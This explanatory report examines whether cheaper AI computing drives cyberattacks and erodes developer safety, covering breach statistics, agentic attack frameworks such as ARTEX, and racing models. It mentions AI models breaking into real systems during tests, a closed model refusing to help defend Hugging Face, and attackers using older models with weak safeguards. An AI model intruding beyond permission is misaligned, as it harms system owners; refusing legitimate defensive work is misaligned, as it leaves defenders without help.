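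A company can know about a flaw and still fail to patch every system that has it, as the credit agency Equifax did in 2017. In March, it learned of a serious flaw in software it used and patched the systems it knew about within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and went unnoticed for 76 days. The breach exposed records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems.

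The race model adds a complication. If attackers speed up from 30 days to 3 and nobody patches any faster, exposure changes like this:

| Days until installation | Exposure before | Exposure after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 days | 0 days |
| 25 | 0 days | 22 days |
| 60 | 30 days | 57 days |

The organisation that patches in 25 days loses all its protection, while the slowest one was already exposed. Faster exploitation alone may therefore make the biggest difference to organisations that patch at an average speed. The slowest suffer more from the growing number of attackers, because they have more unpatched flaws for each new attacker to try.

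Murphy and Stone also argue against waiting for an attack before spending money. If many companies are hit at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and replacing old systems can take years. Companies don't bear the full cost of waiting, either. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The attackers collected about $250,000 in ransom, but the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, including disruption at British hospitals.

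### Whether the flaws could run out

Optimists reply that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so cheap searching could eventually let defenders find and fix most of them. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that as both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same number at random, and the defenders repair all they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws they found that the defenders missed. If each side finds 10, attackers can use about nine. If each finds 50, they can use about 25, but if each finds 90, they can again use only about nine.

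This works only if repairs keep up. If defenders find 90 flaws but repair only 12% of them, the share in Anthropic's November figures, attackers can use about 80. Defenders would do better if both sides tended to find the same flaws, and the duplicate reports curl receives suggest they often do.

Searching for flaws before release avoids the problem, because there is no outside report to handle and nothing for users to install. Google used AI to find a bug in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and it was fixed before that version was released. Murphy and Stone expect this kind of checking to favour defenders in the long run. They consider the advantage small for now, because most of the code in use has already been written and, at the time of their paper, AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. They also leave open whether safer code will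 mean fewer flaws overall, because AI lets people write much more code.

Curl shows little sign yet of running out of flaws. AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes when Mythos found its single vulnerability in May 2026, but a month later Stenberg counted 18 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, and the October release fixed 22. Better tools keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, and new code adds more. Cheap searching is most likely to help developers who check every change to a new program before it ships, while it mainly helps attackers when an old program runs on machines that nobody updates.

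## Whether recorded attacks have risen

Japan's privacy regulator, Britain's cyber security agency and most of the security firms in a Reuters survey reported a sharp rise in attacks in autumn 2026. AI agents carried out some of these attacks, but it is much harder to tell how many of the additional attacks happened because AI had become cheaper, since better models and free hacking tools arrived at around the same time.

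### Japan's count of data breaches

The most detailed official figures come from Japan, where businesses must report certain leaks of personal data. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), in *Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access*, gives these monthly totals:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Size of leak unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 3% |
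| May | 163 | 5.3 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 19% |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 24% |

Reports were already increasing before October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. The daily rate then nearly doubled between April and September and rose fivefold in October.

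These are counts of reports, not break-ins, and the commission assigns each report to the month it arrives. It warns that a company and its data-processing contractor may both report the same incident, so a break-in at a payroll firm with 200 clients could produce 201 reports. On October 7, in the middle of the last counting period, the commission published an alert about large leaks (2026), which may have prompted some companies to check their systems or report sooner.

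The figures also exclude some incidents, including those at government bodies and most financial and telecoms firms. Most of these limitations applied in September too, so they probably don't explain a fivefold rise, although a breach at one big supplier could explain part of it.

The commission's table covers every kind of unauthorised access and doesn't record how many cases involved AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but Japan has no official count of these. The 830 reports are therefore good evidence that breaches rose, but they only weakly support any explanation for the rise.

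### What British and American agencies have seen

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not report a rise in attacks until late November. On September 22, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case on November 3, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

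Three weeks later, the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements are compatible, because attacks could rise a lot and still lag behind the surge in newly discovered flaws. Victims may also take weeks to notice a break-in and report it. The press accounts of the November statement give no figures, so "marked" could mean a 30% increase or a tenfold one.

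The NCSC blames what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs steer a language model through an attack, and their makers designed them for companies to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency as saying attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The agents then try all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession.

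The FBI warned on December 5, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), of campaigns running since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) The notice doesn't count incidents, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) points out. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements show that such attacks are happening across the country, but not how fast their number is growing.

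Some of the disruption that autumn had causes other than attacks. Skinner reports that American officials attributed most of a series of outages at federal agencies and on Microsoft platforms to technical problems, and Johnson mentions that mass patching of AI-discovered flaws seems to have contributed. Counting all the outages as attacks would overstate the rise.

Older British figures show that serious attacks can more than double for reasons other than lower costs. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that the agency received about as many calls for support as before. If cheap attacks had been the main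 cause, there should also have been many more small incidents, and probably more calls.

Geopolitics better explains some of the most serious cases. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers, and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Token costs of a few thousand dollars would not deter a state that wants to spy on a power company.

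### What security firms report

Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%. Some firms compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, so the figures can't be averaged. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, says breaches doubled, but that is the top of the 30–100% range. Kobie also notes that not all security companies agree they are struggling to keep up.

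Sygnia, an Israeli firm in the survey, reported turning away as many victims on October 29 alone as it had from January to June. But rejections can rise much faster than demand. If a firm can take 100 cases a month, it rejects one victim when 101 call and 30 when 130 call, so a 29% increase in demand produces a thirtyfold increase in rejections. Rejected victims then call other firms, so several firms may count the same breach.

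Security firms have a commercial interest in alarming their customers. ReliaQuest, a threat intelligence company, reported in June that AI was making attacks cheaper, faster and harder to spot, and advised companies to use external threat intelligence. But *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports the company's finding that AI hadn't fundamentally changed how intruders work, which is less useful for selling its services. ReliaQuest found that attackers weigh a tool's efficiency against its reliability and cost, so price seems to affect which tools they choose.

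Ransomware figures from earlier in the year show no comparable surge. NCC Group (2026), another security firm, counted 775 attacks worldwide in March, 22% more than in February. Because March has three more days, the daily rate rose by only about 10%. Over the first quarter, attacks fell 3% from the previous quarter. Roodman and Bye's average implies that the price of a given AI ability drops by nearly half in three months, which was evidently not enough by itself to cause a surge in ransomware.

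The year isn't over, so there are no full-year totals for fraud and other losses yet. Those totals may be a poor measure of the number of attacks, because the $6 billion that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29 could dominate them.

### What one campaign cost

Most counts of attacks don't include what the attackers spent, but there is a figure for one campaign. Starting on September 25, a hacker used AI agents to try to break into more than 1,200 websites over several weeks. The agents got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, and used about $5,000 worth of tokens, according to researchers' findings reported by Reuters and cited in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). That is about $4 per target and $50 per breach.

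If prices fell five- to thirteenfold over the previous year, the same tokens would have cost between $25,000 and $65,000 a year earlier, or $250 to $650 per breach. But someone who can extort money from a company like Deere would presumably have paid $650, so for large targets the more important change was probably that agents had become able to carry out the breaches.

The lower price matters more for small targets, where a breach may bring in only a few hundred dollars. It also matters for criminals who don't have $65,000 to risk upfront, and for anyone whose attempts mostly fail, as more than 90% did in this campaign. The $5,000 excludes the hacker's time and the cost of turning access into money.

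Experts who spoke to Forlini emphasised different causes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, mainly credited better tools, especially models' improved coding and ability to use other software. The computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran stressed that agents work around the clock for a fraction of what human attackers cost. The two explanations overlap, because a cheap agent can replace human labour only if it can finish the work.

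### How investigators recognise an AI agent

An agent and a conventional script can leave similar traces in a server's records. The FBI lists several signs of an agent, including very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of passwords found during the attack. For ARTEX, a free framework released in July, the FBI also recommends looking for the word "artex" in file names and in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website.

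Attackers can change that label, as the FBI acknowledges, so this method mostly catches careless attackers. Counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore miss some agents and may mistakenly include some fast scripts. The counts are also likely to rise whenever an agency publishes new instructions on what to look for. The FBI first described ARTEX in detail on November 13, and some victims who then checked their records would have found attacks from August.

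Citing The Hacker News, ThreatRoundup reports that internet scans from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX. About 90% of them first appeared after October 8, when the code was removed from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The removal didn't stop people from using ARTEX, and the publicity may have helped it spread. But some of these panels belong to researchers and companies testing their own defences, and nobody knows how many attacks people launched from each one.

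### What the timing can and cannot show

If cheaper AI caused the rise, attacks should increase after prices fall. They did, but they also increased after several other changes:

| 2026 | Prices, models and tools | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI cuts the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80%; Moonshot releases Kimi K3; ARTEX appears | 212 reports in Japan |
| August | Zhipu releases the cheap and capable GLM-5.3-Flash | 235 reports in Japan; first known misuse of ARTEX |
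| September | Patches continue at record rates, and each one points attackers to a flaw | 303 reports in Japan; start of the rise that the NCSC describes |
| October | ARTEX leaves GitHub but keeps spreading | 830 reports in Japan in 16 days; many security firms see 30% to 100% more breaches |

A rough calculation suggests that price alone can't explain the jump in October. At the fastest rate Roodman and Bye found, 66% a quarter, the price of a given ability falls by about 30% a month. If attackers respond to price about as strongly as the ordinary customers Demirer and colleagues studied, with an elasticity of about one, that fall would produce about 43% more attacks, whereas Japan's daily reports rose by more than 400%.

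Falling prices could more easily explain the earlier, slower rise. At the average rate of 47% a quarter, prices would have fallen by about 65% between April and September. With the same elasticity, attacks would have nearly tripled, which is more than the 83% rise in Japan's reports. But any cause that grew steadily over those months would fit just as well.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Inference is only part of an attacker's costs, which should weaken the response to a price cut. But many kinds of attack may become profitable at about the same price, so another small cut could lead to many more attacks. Criminals also need time to get organised, so the effect of a price cut or a free tool released in July might not appear in recorded attacks until October.

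Small leaks became a smaller share of the total in Japan's figures. Among reports that gave a size, leaks affecting up to 100,000 people made up 96% from April to June and 93% in early October, while the share affecting more than a million people rose from 1.4% to 3.5%. Cheaper attacks should have the opposite effect, because they make less valuable victims worth attacking. This counts only somewhat against price as the main cause, because a small company can hold a lot of data and nearly a quarter of the October reports gave no size.

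### Which other causes fit

The release of free frameworks fits the timing of the rise in attacks best. ARTEX appeared in July, the first known misuse came in August, and attacks rose in September and October. Frameworks also let attackers get more out of models they already had. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers often use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Johnson recounts a case in which an attacker simply pointed an agent at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to the organisation's database.

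The models were also improving. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, argues that the progress of frontier models has changed the risk for every organisation. Stronger models could have made each attempt more likely to succeed even if prices had stayed the same.

The effect of releasing open-weight models is especially hard to separate from the effect of price, because a release both lowers the price and removes the developer's control. A criminal who switches from a closed model to DeepSeek may be saving money, avoiding a ban, or both. Open models also help defenders. When an agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, a closed model refused to help with the defence, so the company used an open one.

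Official price cuts don't matter to attackers who run agents on stolen accounts, because the account holders pay. In October, attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700. Illegal resellers may or may not pass on price cuts, and their price lists are hard to find.

### Whether basic security would have been enough

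The NCSC believes that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the frameworks gave the typical attacker "no new capability". The agents also try so many things so quickly that a company that watches its network should notice them.

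Fixing old flaws can offset a rise in attempted attacks, which is a strong argument against treating the rise as a new kind of threat. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 10% of targets have an old flaw they can use, there are 100 breaches. If attempts increase tenfold but companies fix most of these flaws, so that only 1% of targets are exposed, there are still 100 breaches. A company that hasn't installed last year's patches should do that before it buys a product to detect AI agents.

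The argument doesn't rule out a role for lower costs, though, because many careless companies had escaped attack only because searching for their mistakes was expensive. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without up-to-date patches. That prediction is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but it was about AI tools in general and didn't depend on their price.

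Preventable attacks can still be hard to prevent. The backlog of unpatched flaws shows that many organisations can't keep up with the repairs they already know about. The NCSC can also describe only the attacks it has seen. Noisy attacks on old flaws are the easiest to notice, so quieter ones may be underrepresented, and the agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

### Data that would isolate the effect of price

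The best evidence would come from a price cut that left the model itself unchanged. OpenAI's July price cuts were close to ideal because they were steepest for the smallest GPT-5.6 model and didn't change the price of the largest. If price matters to attackers, attempted misuse should have risen most on the smallest model.

Suppose attempted attacks rose from 100 to 300 a week on the smallest model and from 100 to 150 on the largest. If the two would otherwise have followed the same trend, the price cut doubled attacks on the smallest model, from an expected 150 to 300. OpenAI would also have to check whether those attackers had moved from another model, since switching doesn't add to the total. Only OpenAI has the records to do this, and they include only the misuse it detects.

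As a second test, researchers could check whether attacks increase when one seller of an open-weight model cuts its price and the others don't. They would need several sellers to share abuse records, and they would still miss attacks by people who run the model on their own machines.

Researchers could use decoy computers to measure attempted attacks directly, including the ones that fail. The decoys would have to stay the same for a year or more, so that a rise in visits couldn't come from changes to them. Researchers would record every attempt, separately estimate how many came from agents, and keep using the same method even after better ones appeared. If they also recorded which framework and model each agent seemed to use, they could see whether attacks jump when a new tool comes out or climb gradually as tokens get cheaper.

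## When cheaper computing makes competing developers more or less careful

Developers decide how safe a model is to begin with, and attackers and defenders mostly work with the model they get. Cheaper computing lets a developer do more safety work for the same money. It also lowers the cost of building a more capable system, and a developer afraid of falling behind may spend the savings on that instead. Which effect is larger depends a lot on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

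### How computing buys performance and safety

Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing at a given price and split it between performance and safety. Performance follows this formula:

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

B is the developer's productivity, and β is the percentage by which performance rises when performance computing rises by 1%. If β is 0.5, quadrupling performance computing doubles performance.

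Safety takes the form of odds. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster.

odds of safety = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ performance^θ

A is the productivity of safety work, and α is the percentage by which the odds improve when safety computing rises by 1%. θ (theta) is about the percentage by which the odds fall when performance rises by 1%. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and if θ is negative, a more capable system is easier to make safe.

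A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so one with a performance of 60 beats a rival with 40 in 60% of cases. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If two developers are each 90% safe, the chance of no disaster is 81%. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer an additional amount, so a developer's expected payoff is:

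(chance of no disaster × chance of winning × prize) − (chance of disaster × disaster cost) − computing bill

Suppose the prize is $10 billion and a disaster would cost each developer $5 billion. If both are 90% safe, each of two equal developers can expect to gain $4.05 billion from the prize and lose $0.95 billion to disasters, which leaves $3.1 billion to cover computing. Harm to anyone else is an externality, so this calculation leaves it out.

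### When a lower price reduces safety

If the developers are identical, a lower price of computing reduces safety if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. When θ is above that ratio, safety computing would have to grow faster than performance computing to keep the odds of a disaster constant.

With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose a developer starts with 9 to 1 odds of a safe outcome and doubles both kinds of computing, which multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1, and the chance of safety rises from 90% to about 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1, and the chance drops to about 88.3%.

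This calculation shows only the returns to scale, meaning what happens when both inputs grow by the same factor. In the full equilibrium, developers also change how they split their computing. Jensen and colleagues don't work through this case, but their equations can be solved for two developers facing a disaster cost of half the prize:

| θ | Both inputs double | Equilibrium after the price halves | Equilibrium after a tenfold price fall |
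| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 88.3% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

(Each figure is the chance that one developer doesn't cause a disaster, starting from 90%.)

The equilibrium changes are smaller because developers put more of their budget into safety when the risk rises and less when it falls. But a drop from 90% to 88% in each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster still raises its chance of causing one by a fifth, from 10% to 12%.

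Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and found that the rule about θ held each time, but they didn't prove it. The model has only one round of decisions, and developers can't enter or leave the race.

### What is known about theta

There is little direct evidence on θ. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied the effect of computing on performance much more than its effect on safety. They point to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, which found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scaled similarly as language models got larger. This suggests that θ may be modest for everyday problems such as offensive or dangerous answers. However, the paper compared models by size rather than by the computing used on them, and it provides little evidence about disasters.

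There is reason to expect a higher θ for loss of control. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape their control. This assumption is plausible, but it isn't a measured result. If θ is low for everyday mistakes and high for loss of control, cheaper computing could lead to chatbots that make fewer everyday mistakes while making a catastrophe more likely.

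A developer could roughly estimate θ from its own records. If it doubled performance computing between two models and had to triple safety computing to keep the accident rate the same, θ would be above the threshold, and cheaper computing would tend to reduce safety. But this works only for accidents that happen often enough to measure their rate. For a disaster that has never happened, the developer would have to rely on tests that may not predict it.

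### When only one developer gets the discount

In the cases so far, every developer pays the same price for computing. A new chip that anyone can buy comes close to lowering that price equally for all, but an efficiency improvement that one company keeps to itself is more like a discount for that company alone. Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount for one developer can lower safety, while a large enough one can bring the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%.

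A developer far ahead gains little from getting further ahead. If two developers both have a performance of 10, a 10% improvement raises one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. If a developer has 90 and its rival has 10, the same improvement raises the leader's chance only from 90% to 90.8%. The leader also has more to lose from a disaster, because it would probably have won the prize, so it can put its cheap computing into safety. A small discount doesn't remove the competitive pressure, so if θ is high, the developer spends too much of the savings on performance.

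The hopeful result for large discounts depends on the prize being fixed. If a better system is worth more money, or if the leader wants advanced AI sooner, the leader has a reason to keep moving quickly even without a serious rival. That seems closer to the AI industry, where more capable models bring in more revenue, so the result is probably too optimistic.

Giving the discount to the more careful developer can even backfire. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, a discount for the developer that feared disasters more led its less careful rival to cut back on safety to keep up. A discount for the less careful developer sometimes worked better, because it eased the pressure on that developer and the careful one didn't cut back on safety as much in response.

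### When inference counts as a development cost

The price in the model is for computing that developers use to build AI systems, whereas inference is often used to serve customers. The model applies to inference during development, such as when agents write code and run experiments, when an AI system produces practice answers during training, or when a developer tests a new system for dangerous behaviour.

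This could be a large part of the computing developers use. Gan cites accounts in which one leading developer spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. That figure includes training runs as well as inference, so cheaper inference affects a smaller share.

Cheaper service to customers could also free up chips for development. In a company filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. If serving the same customers takes half as many chips, the developer can use the rest for development. But Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of about one implies that customers would use twice as much if the price halved, so serving them would take as many chips as before.

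The model also uses a single price for all computing, although cheaper inference may lower the cost of some kinds of work more than others. If it halved the price of safety computing alone, perhaps because testing uses a lot of inference, the chance of a safe outcome in the example above would rise from 90% to about 91.2%, even with θ at 1.5. If it halved the price of performance computing alone, the chance would fall to about 88.2%. So when θ is high, the effect of cheaper inference on safety depends heavily on whether safety work or capability work uses more inference.

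### When customers pay for safety

Developers can also gain from safety because customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells language model access to several competing firms, which use it to build products. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or a damaged reputation when this happens. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer.

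The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies add whatever further training is worthwhile for them before competing for customers. If the provider does more training, the agencies do less, but the total amount of training never falls.

Competition generally leads the agencies to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry. For example, suppose five agencies sell very similar products, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency wants almost twice as much safety training as would maximise total profit. That isn't necessarily too much for the public, because total profit ignores any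 harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for.

The provider may do too little training, because training makes the model safer for every agency but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it captures half of each agency's gain through a flat subscription, and the value of its data grows with the square root of the amount of data, it may do only about a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for more training, but each one bargains alone.

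Tsoy also finds that an increase in costs that safety training can't reduce, such as inference, lowers total safety investment or leaves it unchanged. The paper doesn't examine falling inference prices, but its result implies that they would raise safety investment or leave it unchanged. Firms would use the model more, so each improvement in its safety would prevent more accidents.

Accidents can still increase when safety investment rises. Suppose cheaper inference increases use by 10%, the agencies do some of their own training, and, as before, doubling the safety data halves the accident rate. The formulas then imply about 5% more safety training and about 5% fewer preventable accidents per use. Because use grows by 10%, the total number of preventable accidents still rises by about 5%.

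A price war between providers might harm safety less than expected. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, competition lowers fees but not safety investment, because extra safety still pays for itself. This assumes that customers can't switch too easily and that providers can always fund worthwhile investments, which a company losing billions may be unable to do.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI saves the firms only a modest amount. A very large fall in inference costs could make the second assumption false. The model is therefore most useful for small price changes and everyday accidents, where a firm has a good chance of paying for its own mistakes.

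### When a catastrophe would hit everyone

Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the opposite extreme, in which a single failure ruins both rivals. The first to deploy pays an investment cost and takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both suffer the same loss. Tan argues that the size of this loss then has no effect on the decision to go first, because a rival that waits suffers it too. A developer prefers to lead once the prize is larger than

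I ÷ [(1 − 2S) × π]

where I is the investment cost, S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser, and π is the chance that the system is safe.

Suppose the investment costs $8 billion, the winner takes everything, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 billion. Each would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds $10 billion, but the expected profit from deploying is positive only if the prize exceeds $35 billion. When the prize is between those values, both race to deploy even though they expect to lose money, because each expects the other to deploy. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

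Tan doesn't study the price of computing, but the formula suggests what would happen if cheaper computing lowered the investment cost to $4 billion. The race would start at a prize of $5 billion, and deployment would become profitable at $30 billion. The range between them would be just as wide as before, but the rivals would start racing for a smaller prize.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a catastrophe is equally likely whichever rival goes first. If waiting gives both rivals time to make their systems safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can pause while safety catches up, and both greater danger and faster safety progress make the pause easier to sustain. Cheaper computing could therefore help if it speeds up safety work more than development, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety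 advances almost as fast as development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that countries may choose a moratorium out of self-interest if losing control of AI would harm them more than winning would benefit them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety improvement competing developers might undo by moving faster. In the main scenario, three developers race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the same limit on capability research, that stage would take 69 months and the chance would drop to 6%.

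Now suppose safety research in this model becomes 25% more productive. If the developers kept using 50% of their computing for capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because the danger is lower, each developer has less reason to hold back. They raise the share to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. With larger improvements in productivity, the extra capability research cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk.

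In the model, each developer also puts more of its computing into capability research when there are more developers. The share is 11% with two developers, 50% with three, and 95%, the most the model allows, with four. Cheaper computing could therefore intensify the race by letting more companies compete, but the rising cost of the most advanced systems may keep them out. If each new company also adds its own danger, the existing ones may slow down somewhat, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

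Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and the 75% starting point comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model treats the growth of computing as given, so it can't show how a change in the price of computing would affect the race.

### How people behave in an experimental race

Some evidence on how people respond to this kind of pressure comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback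 and lose everything they had earned. The risk for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for one round, that player wins the prize and can expect about 103 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, they can expect only about 27 points each.

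The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices.

The rival's last choice seemed to matter more. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead also seemed more careful, but the evidence is weaker because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

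In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and chose more extreme strategies than people did, so simulated players are a doubtful substitute for human ones, even if they are cheap to run.

The experiment didn't vary the price of computing, and the players risked only their own earnings, not a disaster for everyone. If real developers also copy each other's risks, a price cut could reduce safety even at companies that gain nothing from it, because they may copy a company that uses its savings to move faster and less carefully. Copying could also improve safety if a leading company used its savings to be more careful and its rivals could see this.

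## What developers spend on safety and on testing before release

AI developers publish very little about their safety budgets, which makes it harder for rivals to see how careful a company is and copy it. Their spending on computing is much better known. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's computing spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

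One per cent of Anthropic's computing would be worth about $100 million a quarter. That would pay for a lot of safety work, but these figures don't show how much the company spends on safety.

### What the accounts contain

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has had to publish detailed accounts. The November version, described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), put revenue for the quarter at about $17 billion. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Some of those donations may fund safety research, but readers can't tell how much from the charge.

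Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. Epoch AI also couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest, so the breakdown doesn't give an upper limit on what the company pays its safety researchers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses another measure, the amount of safety research each company publishes. The aim was to check a ranking that many people in AI safety believe, which puts Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI behind it, Meta and xAI further down, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek last.

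Publications are a poor way to rank AI companies by how much of their research is about safety. In a discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one commenter objected that leading companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. If a company had 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and published all of the safety projects but only 20 of the others, half of its papers would be about safety, although only a fifth of its projects were. DeepMind also publishes a lot of general science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

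### What counts as safety spending

Safety staff numbers are hard to compare because companies disagree on what safety work is. Suppose that, at a company with 5,000 employees, 40 study how to keep advanced models under control, 60 protect its computers from thieves, and 200 deal with customers who misuse its products. Safety staff make up 0.8% of employees if only the first group is counted, 2% if the first two are, and 6% if all three are.

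Some spending is hard to categorise. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company blames both poor operational security and the models' own behaviour, so the cost of the changes could belong to the security budget, the research budget or both.

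Even with a clear definition, a safety budget can grow and shrink at the same time. Here is an invented company:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All computing | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Safety computing | $100 million | $200 million |
| Safety's share | 5% | 2.5% |
| Routine checks the safety budget could buy | 1 million | 10 million |
| Full tests of the newest model it could buy instead | 1,000 | 667 |

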